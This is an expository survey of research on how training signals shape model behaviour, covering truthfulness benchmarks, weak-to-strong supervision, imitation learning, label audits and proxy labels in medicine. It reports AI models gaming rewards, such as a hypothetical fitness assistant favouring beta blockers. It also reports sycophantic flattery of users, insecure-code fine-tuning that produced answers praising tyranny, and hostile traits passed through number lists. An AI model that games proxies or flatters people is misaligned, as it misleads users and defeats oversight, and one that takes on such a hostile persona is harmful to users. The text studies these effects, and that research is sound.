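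The more serious objection is that few tasks have a score as reliable as a game's. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, could easily play millions of games, and learned the true result of each one. Proof-checking software is similarly strict. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier programs of this kind did not move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. They think many real-world measures could serve as substitutes, such as exam results, heart rates, profits and carbon dioxide levels. A neural network could combine these to suit each user's goal, and the user's feedback could correct the combination.

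Most of these measurements are proxies for what people want. Suppose a fitness assistant earns rewards when its user's resting heart rate falls. Exercise lowers it, but so do beta blockers, a common heart medicine that doesn't make anyone fitter. An assistant that only imitated good trainers would rarely suggest the pills, because good trainers rarely do, but one that maximised the reward might come to prefer them, as the models with a faulty grader came to prefer the mistake the grader never caught. The user's feedback could correct this if the user noticed, but a user pleased by the falling heart rate would give the assistant a good rating.

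## Language models trained on others' answers and ratings

Most questions people ask a language model have no fixed rules that determine the right answer, as the rules of chess determine who won a game. Experimenters therefore choose questions whose answers they already know, train models on signals from different sources, and check how often each model is right.

### Misconceptions in raw text

If most people who write about a subject believe something false, a base model's most likely continuation is false too. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested how often this happens. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They threw out draft questions that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, reliably got right, and used the results to write more. The models answered at temperature 0, and the researchers judged the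 answers.

The best model, a GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions. A person with internet access answered 94 per cent of a sample of them truthfully. These figures overstate how well the model did, because "No comment" counted as true. Only 21 per cent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's.

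Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you get seven years of bad luck. The researchers had favoured questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong, which alone could have produced this trend, but it also appeared in a model family they had not used to select questions. On similarly worded questions about ordinary facts, larger models did better. The most likely explanation is that the larger models had learned more accurately what people write.

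The trend has since ended. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from the test's creators, reports that more capable models now tend to score higher, and that size seems to help even base models. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, close to human level. But base models still score well below chatbots of similar general ability, so much of the improvement seems to come from later training rather than from raw text. It is unclear why base models stopped getting worse with size. Newer training text may contain more corrections of popular myths, or it may contain the test itself. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the questions have leaked into training data.

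Among more recent models, *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) reports TruthfulQA scores of 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 81.9 for Qwen3-235B, two large Chinese open-weight models. Such scores need careful interpretation, because TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision procedure could reach 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. Several of the wrong options often paraphrase one another, so the odd one out is a good guess. The test's creators responded with a version that has one right and one wrong answer. Nearly all models did better on it, which suggests that they had not been relying on the trick.

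### Labels from a weaker model

OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether people could one day train systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model to stand in for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large base model on the result. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

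$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right 56.6 per cent of the time. A newer network reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, or about 42 per cent. A higher share recovered doesn't always mean a better student. A second, less capable network reached only 60.7 per cent with AlexNet's labels but recovered 58 per cent of its gap, because it reached just 63.7 per cent with correct ones.

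The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers |
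| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% with closer pairs | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Predicting raters' choices for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training on the text of the conversations, without the ratings |

To reinforce the student's own answers, Burns and colleagues replaced each weak label with a blend of that label and the student's current answer. For the largest students, the weight on their own answers rose to three quarters. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The method made results slightly worse when student and supervisor were close in size.

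The weak result on raters' choices is the most worrying for supervising stronger systems, because developers use models trained on such choices to grade chatbots.

#### How many mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Those students must have copied some mistakes, because a student that rejected every mistake would agree only when its supervisor was right.

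Suppose that on a yes-or-no task, a supervisor labels 70 of 100 examples correctly, and the student gets 76 right and agrees with the supervisor on 84. The student must then have matched 65 of the 70 correct labels, copied 19 of the 30 mistakes and corrected the other 11. On any such task, a student agrees with its supervisor more often than it is right exactly when it copies more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. With the blended labels, agreement fell below the student's accuracy in a few of the most successful cases, so those students corrected more mistakes than they copied.

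Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. This matches the theory that a student gains from the errors it can't easily represent. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. When the researchers cheated by using correct answers to choose when to stop training, the share recovered rose by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on raters' choices. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the same drift back towards the supervisor, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites research in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

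Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error in the labels but kept the number the same. The student did much better than its labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on the supervisor when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, which let the student reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt. The share recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the blended labels raised it only to about 5 per cent.

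These results limit how far the encouraging numbers apply to human supervisors. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing may find human mistakes easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They add that the training text for their student models already included examples of people doing the tasks well, and that no such examples would exist for a task beyond human ability.

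#### Attempts to close the gap

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied the problem again using small open models and a dataset of preferred chatbot answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, recovered 97 per cent after another five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods works much like Dawid and Skene's, but also retrains the student in every round.

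Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics but 47 per cent on programming. A trial of the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, produced no significant gain. The automated researchers could also submit unlimited sets of predictions for scoring against the correct labels. The student never trained on those labels, but they guided the search for a method, and someone supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer wouldn't have them.

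Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to judge from a supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was correct. They trained this filter on one set of general-knowledge questions with known answers, then used it on others. With a supervisor that was right 43.1 per cent of the time, a student with 13 billion parameters scored as follows:

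| Training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% |
| Filtered weak labels | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The student was far better than its supervisor before any training, and training on the unfiltered labels raised its score by less than one point. Burns and colleagues measure from the supervisor's score, so by their measure the student recovered 83 per cent of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained student's score instead, which gives 12 per cent and better reflects what the student learned from the labels.

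Filtering worked mainly because it found correct labels. In a test with a different supervisor, 98 per cent of the labels the filter kept were correct. Filtering worked less well when the researchers moved it to another type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Reward models can also lose accuracy when the test data differs from the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on datasets they hadn't trained on. Using plain weak labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 1.15 percentage points on average, while training on one dataset and testing on another lowered it by 5.22 points even with correct labels.

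### Style and ability in a stronger model's answers

Developers more often use a stronger model as the teacher. After ChatGPT appeared, many groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and announced that they had nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such models with up to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models did hardly better than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming.

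The raters were responding to the confident tone and tidy structure that the imitators had picked up from ChatGPT. Every training example shows that style, but very few contain any particular fact. On a set of factual questions, the base model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 per cent. Training it to imitate ChatGPT broadly lowered the score to 15, while training it on 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers to questions of the same type raised the score to 27, not far below ChatGPT's own 31. So the models could learn some ability from answers, but only when the examples concentrated on it.

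Later work weakened the paper's pessimistic conclusion. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples collected largely with its reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0 per cent when it was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

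R1's answers include long written reasoning, with false starts and corrections, so they show how to reach an answer as well as what it is. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which part of such examples matters. A student trained on solutions that ended in wrong answers was only 3.2 per cent less accurate than one trained on correct solutions. Shuffling or deleting the steps reduced accuracy much more. The student seems to have learned habits such as checking results and backing up after mistakes, even from solutions with wrong answers. It could do this partly because it already knew a great deal of mathematics. Wrong final answers would matter more to a model learning facts from them.

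### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Even after wrong answers are filtered out, training data can pass on traits of the model that generated it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training.

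Worse traits passed on in the same way. One teacher had become hostile after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists, but its student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of an ordinary teacher.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the teacher is the student's starting model plus a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters, and $J$ is a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a training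 step that reduces this difference moves the student's parameters in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. Comparing that direction with the teacher's own change gives

$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the argument no longer applies.

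The proof covers a single small training step, while practical training takes many steps on sampled words instead of full sets of probabilities. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced most of the effect to a few places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. When they left those places out of training, the preference mostly failed to transfer. Rewording the prompts also usually suppressed the transfer. A developer who trains a model on the output of its own earlier models still has reason to worry, because inspecting the text for bad content would not reveal the preference.

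### Insecure code and the kind of author who writes it

The hostile teacher came from an earlier experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the holes. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave answers such as praise for tyrants or for enslaving humanity about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

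A second experiment in the same paper supports Marks and colleagues' explanation that the model infers a malicious author. When users in the training data requested the same insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model stayed almost entirely harmless.

Research into the model's internal workings also supports the explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern of activity that, in ordinary training text, was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened this pattern. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a harmful model behave better. Because the researchers changed the pattern directly, this is better evidence than a correlation would be.

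If a model infers a character from the answers it is trained on, bad answers should do less damage when something else explains them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to be malicious to every training example and removed it for testing. The model learned much less general hostility than it did without the instruction. This fits the idea of an inferred character, since obedience now explains the answers. But it also fits a simpler account, in which a model that already gives bad answers when told to needs to change less during training.

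Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. This took a larger change in parameters than making the model harmful in general, so gradient descent tends to reach the general version first. The two explanations are compatible, because a base model that has learned to write for villains already has the mechanisms for being harmful in general.

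The idea that a model infers an author from its training data can't explain the owl experiment, though. If the lists of numbers were evidence about their author, models from other families should have picked it up too, and mostly they didn't. Language models seem to acquire traits from their teachers in at least two ways, one that depends on what the answers mean and one that depends on how similar the teacher and student networks are.

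### Raters who like agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether training on preference labels teaches models to flatter. They first showed that five leading chatbots of the time deferred to users in several ways. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

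The researchers looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of human preferences. They had a language model describe each pair of answers by features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's views, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Agreement with the user was among the most influential features, and both agreement and truthfulness made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

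Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model scored a well-written answer endorsing a user's misconception above a short, true correction 95 per cent of the time. When the true answer also explained the mistake helpfully, the model scored it higher much more often, though it still sometimes favoured the false answer, as people did.

Selecting the chatbot's answers by their reward increased some forms of flattery and reduced others. The model already flattered users before reinforcement learning began, so raters are only one source of the behaviour. The grader's instructions also affect which answers are selected. When the researchers prompted the same reward model to favour truthful answers, it selected more truthful ones from the same candidates.

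Newer chatbots still flatter users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, including when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got a flattering reply about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. If developers train models on ratings like these, they will reward the flattery that causes these harms.

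A chatbot isn't always wrong to give way to a user, which makes sycophancy harder to measure. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots changed their position in 58 per cent of cases, but about three quarters of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. A rater who rewards a chatbot for accepting a correction may therefore be rewarding it for fixing a real mistake.

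### Copying solutions or earning rewards on the same task

These studies all vary the source of the signal, whereas Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, kept the task fixed and compared two training methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). A model with 11 billion parameters had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24 in one task, and follow directions through a city in the other. After some initial fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further with either more demonstrations (SFT) or rewards for success (RL).

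They tested each model with a changed rule, which the prompt explained. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 during training but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model had to say "left" or "right" instead of naming a compass direction. On the versions that presented everything as text, accuracy under the new rules changed as follows:

| Task | Before further training | After more demonstrations | After rewards |
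|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The demonstrations had taught the models to treat a king as a 10 whatever the prompt said. That habit fitted every example because the rule in the prompt never changed. The rule didn't change during reinforcement learning either, so the rewards couldn't have taught the model to take the rule from the prompt. Reinforcement learning seems instead to have done less damage than the demonstrations to the model's existing ability to do so.

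In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, across several tasks, how much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers from the starting model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. When the researchers constructed demonstrations that were correct but as close as possible to the starting model's answers, models forgot even less with supervised learning than with reinforcement learning. The difference therefore came from the answers used for training, and an outside expert's answers are usually further from what the model would have written.

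*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) challenged the card-game result. It varied the instructions during fine-tuning so that a model could no longer match its demonstrations while ignoring the prompt. The fine-tuned models then handled new rules well. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped them with harder problems, and with both changes they matched or beat models trained with rewards. Chu and colleagues' results do show a risk of training on narrow demonstrations, but they don't justify the broad claim in their paper's title.

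### Whether fine-tuning adds abilities or selects them

Several of these results depend on what the model knew before fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed more generally that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from raw text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers to new prompts to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons.

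Gudibande and colleagues' experiment weakens that evidence by showing that raters can mistake style for ability. Tests with definite answers give mixed results. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised a strong model's score on competition mathematics to 57.1 per cent with only 817 worked solutions. Zhou and colleagues would predict this, because the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics. But in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks kept improving as they added examples, long after the style of the answers had stopped changing.

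In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether training with rewards gives models new abilities or only selects among solutions they can already produce. They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Models trained with rewards did better than their base models on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems. The rewards had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's solutions solved problems that their base models could not. This is evidence against Zhou and colleagues' view of demonstrations, since these demonstrations taught the models something their base models lacked.

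The finding about rewards may reflect how briefly those models were trained. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) continued reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and the resulting model solved some problems that the base model failed at every attempt. The trained model may have learned a method on easier problems and applied it to these.

Even when fine-tuning only selects among behaviors a base model already has, the labels determine which ones it selects. A base model can write secure or insecure code, and it can correct a user or flatter one. If a thousand good examples are enough to bring out a helpful assistant, a similar number of bad ones may bring out a harmful one. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 bad examples to do this, and Wang and colleagues repaired a harmful model with a few hundred good ones.

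Zhou and colleagues' tests also showed that the content of the examples matters. They fine-tuned a smaller model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and had ChatGPT grade the model's helpfulness on a six-point scale. The model scored 3.83 when trained on answers they had filtered for quality and 3.33 when trained on unfiltered answers. Training it on more answers of the same quality made almost no difference.

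## Errors found in real labels and in deployed systems

Researchers who plant errors in their data know where the errors are, but auditors of ordinary data have to find them, usually without a list of correct answers. Rechecking every label in a large dataset by hand costs too much, so auditors first pick out the labels that look suspicious and then ask people to check those.

### How auditors find wrong labels

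Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Their method, called confident learning, works roughly like this:

1. A model predicts the label of every example, having trained only on other examples.
2. The auditors compare its predictions with the labels and estimate how often members of each class carry the label of each other class. For instance, a photograph of a tiger is more likely to have the label "cheetah" than "CD player". Adding up these estimates gives the expected number of errors.
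3. They flag that number of examples, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers a different label.
4. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, look at each flagged example and choose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three choose the given label, the auditors count it as an error.

On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors. The confirmed errors made up at least 3.3 per cent of labels across the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a large collection of doodles. In ImageNet, the photograph collection researchers have used most to compare image classifiers, the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 labels, about 6 per cent.

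These are minimum figures, because nobody had looked at the labels that the method did not flag. For ImageNet, experts therefore examined one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 categories, along with a sample of the flagged ones:

| Images and reviewers | Given label right | Model's label right | Both right | Neither right | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, paid workers | 57.9% | 24.7% | 11.1% | 6.4% | 5 seconds |
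| Flagged, experts | 58.7% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 67 seconds |
| Not flagged, experts | 84.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 67 seconds |

The experts objected to 16 per cent of the unflagged labels. Unflagged images make up nearly nine tenths of the test set, so Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the share of faulty labels is closer to 20 per cent than to 6 per cent.

Confident learning can detect a wrong label only if the model predicts a different one. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the errors they confirmed are mainly systematic, with labellers confusing particular pairs of classes. But if a mistake is common enough for the model to learn, as with the hospital's X-rays that have a suspicious area behind a rib, the model predicts the same wrong label, so confident learning doesn't flag it.

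In the human stage, workers and experts upheld almost the same share of the flagged labels, but workers more often accepted the model's suggestion when experts thought both labels were wrong. Someone who spends five seconds on a picture of an unfamiliar bird may well pick one of the two names shown.

### How corrections changed the ranking of models

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 published image classifiers. Removing the faulty labels left the ranking on ImageNet largely unchanged, because most of the labels were already right. The ranking changed drastically on the roughly 1,400 images for which a majority of workers agreed on a different label. There, a large network called NASNet ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

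Theory predicts this pattern when test labels repeat the systematic errors of the training labels. Enough such errors also affect the whole ranking of models. The researchers simulated noisier datasets by removing correctly labelled images at random. When mislabelled images made up about 9 per cent of the test set, compared with 2.9 per cent originally, ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, so a designer who had only those would have chosen it.

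The reason the larger networks did worse is less certain. They may have had enough capacity to learn labellers' habits that smaller networks could not. Their designers may also have chosen features of the networks because those features raised scores on these same faulty test labels. Northcutt and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not distinguish their effects. The audit may also have contributed, because a ResNet-50 picked out the suspicious ImageNet labels and proposed the corrections. This favours networks whose predictions resemble a ResNet-50's, and the ResNet-50 in the comparison rose to second place.

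### Tests that reject working programs

For programming tasks, automatic tests often take the place of labels. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, gives a model a description of a real software bug and runs tests on its repair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, tests in the original version were often too specific, and many bug descriptions were too vague. In 2024 the company had three software engineers independently vet each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the Verified version.

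OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the repair that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not include. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

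If no honest attempt could pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score on the whole set would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. But some models did pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning shows that it had memorized a detail from a later version of the software. The benchmark's problems come from public code, and every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or official fixes. The faulty tests therefore failed models that followed the instructions, unless those models had also memorized the answer.

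These are systematic errors in a grader, and their cause is well established, because an engineer can point to the line of the test that rejects a correct repair. Their frequency is less clear. The reviewers looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, whereas Zhu and Kang's figure of 62 per cent for database queries came from a random sample. This selection also meant that the audit could find tests that were too strict but would mostly miss tests that were too lenient, because a problem looks solved when its test accepts a wrong program. In reinforcement learning, such wrong acceptances did more damage than wrong rejections.

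### Disagreement without a mistake

Auditors' counts of errors include many labels that are not clearly wrong. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as errors, 597 were on images where most workers accepted both labels, which can happen when a photograph shows two objects. For another 598, no answer had a majority. Among the unflagged images that experts objected to, more than half had two valid labels. Excluding those images lowers the share of faulty labels among the unflagged images from 16 per cent to about 7 per cent.

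Northcutt and colleagues count 725 errors in a test set of 25,000 film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. In 552 of the 725, the workers reached no majority for either answer. The labels come from the number of stars each reviewer gave the film. If the target is the reviewer's opinion, a lukewarm review with seven stars out of ten is correctly labeled positive, even if half of all readers would call the text negative. The workers instead judged how the text sounded to them.

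Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, measured how much such a difference can matter. The dataset contains 18,485 short clips from telephone conversations in Tamil, a South Indian language, and is meant to teach voice assistants whether a caller who pauses has finished or is still thinking. At first, the labels came from a simple rule. It labeled the speaker finished if the other person started talking, and unfinished if the pause fell inside one segment of the written transcript.

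A listener then judged 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9 per cent of the "finished" labels but only 44.4 per cent of the "unfinished" ones. Many of the disputed clips came from people who completed a sentence, paused and began another. The listener had to judge whether the sentence was complete, which was also the detector's intended task. The rule labelled clips by whether the speaker went on, so its labels were proxy labels for completeness.

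Santhoshkumar spent $5.69 to replace the rule with a Google model that labelled each clip from its audio. The model reversed 53 per cent of the labels on pauses inside a transcript segment, close to the 56 per cent that the listener had rejected. The final labels are an estimated 97.1 per cent accurate, an average of 99.3 per cent on undisputed clips and 93.5 per cent on disputed ones, weighted by how common each kind is.

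That figure is uncertain because it depends on one person who heard each clip once, and with 197 clips, chance alone could move it by about two points either way. The listener also got at least three clips wrong. All seven models that Santhoshkumar tried gave the opposite answer on those clips, and a second hearing showed that the models were right. This check could only reveal mistakes that the models did not share. For now the uncertainty makes little practical difference, since the best detector matches only 86.1 per cent of the labels.

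### The people who do the labelling

Working conditions could explain some label errors. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Data workers label examples, rate chatbots' answers and check search results, usually for contractors of the large technology companies. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents said they regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. Many tasks come with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers who get these estimates said the time is often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained of unclear standards for evaluating the work. The median wage was $15 an hour.

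A union has an interest in reporting bad conditions, and 160 people may not represent the whole workforce. The survey also recorded workers' opinions of their own accuracy, and nobody checked their labels against correct ones. It is good evidence that many labellers feel rushed and poorly prepared, but weak evidence of how many wrong labels result.

Workers who hurry may make random errors, or they may all take the same shortcut, such as accepting the answer on the screen or preferring the longer of two replies. Workers in the ImageNet audit may have taken such a shortcut, because the five-second workers rejected about as many labels as the 67-second experts but leaned towards the suggested correction. The experts also had more knowledge and could look things up, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time. Unclear instructions are more likely than haste to cause systematic errors,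 because each worker settles on an interpretation and applies it to every similar case.

### Medical costs in place of illness

None of these audits would have found the fault in a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, because its labels were accurate. The extra care was for the sickest patients, but the program's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It gave each patient a risk score based on past insurance claims, and those in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for closer attention from nurses and doctors.

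Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the scores of about 6,000 Black and 44,000 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the scheme's cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings, so the difference did not come only from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

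The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and differences in the treatment that doctors offer. A person who needs an operation and doesn't get one has lower medical costs, so the program scored that person as healthier than they were. A more accurate prediction of cost would have preserved the gap.

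To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained new models on the same records and changed only the label:

| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the highest-risk patients |
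|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The evidence that the proxy label was at fault is about as strong as evidence from a real system gets, because an experiment that kept the patients and inputs the same showed that replacing the label changes who gets help. The program's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with health. With the new label, the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients, among patients with equal scores, was 84 per cent smaller.

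The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it depends on diagnoses. People who seldom see a doctor are likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, so the better label probably still underestimates the needs of patients with the poorest access to care.

### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may leave out a cause of pain inside the knee. Radiologists use a grading system from the 1950s, which researchers developed mainly by studying White British patients.

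Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They trained a network on knee X-rays from a study of more than 4,000 Americans, with each patient's own report of pain as the label. They then compared Black patients with other patients whose knees had the same severity, measured first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

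The racial gap in pain was 9 per cent smaller when comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade, and 43 per cent smaller when comparing patients with the same network prediction. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The network's predictions accounted for less of the racial gap when the researchers trained it on a less diverse group of patients.

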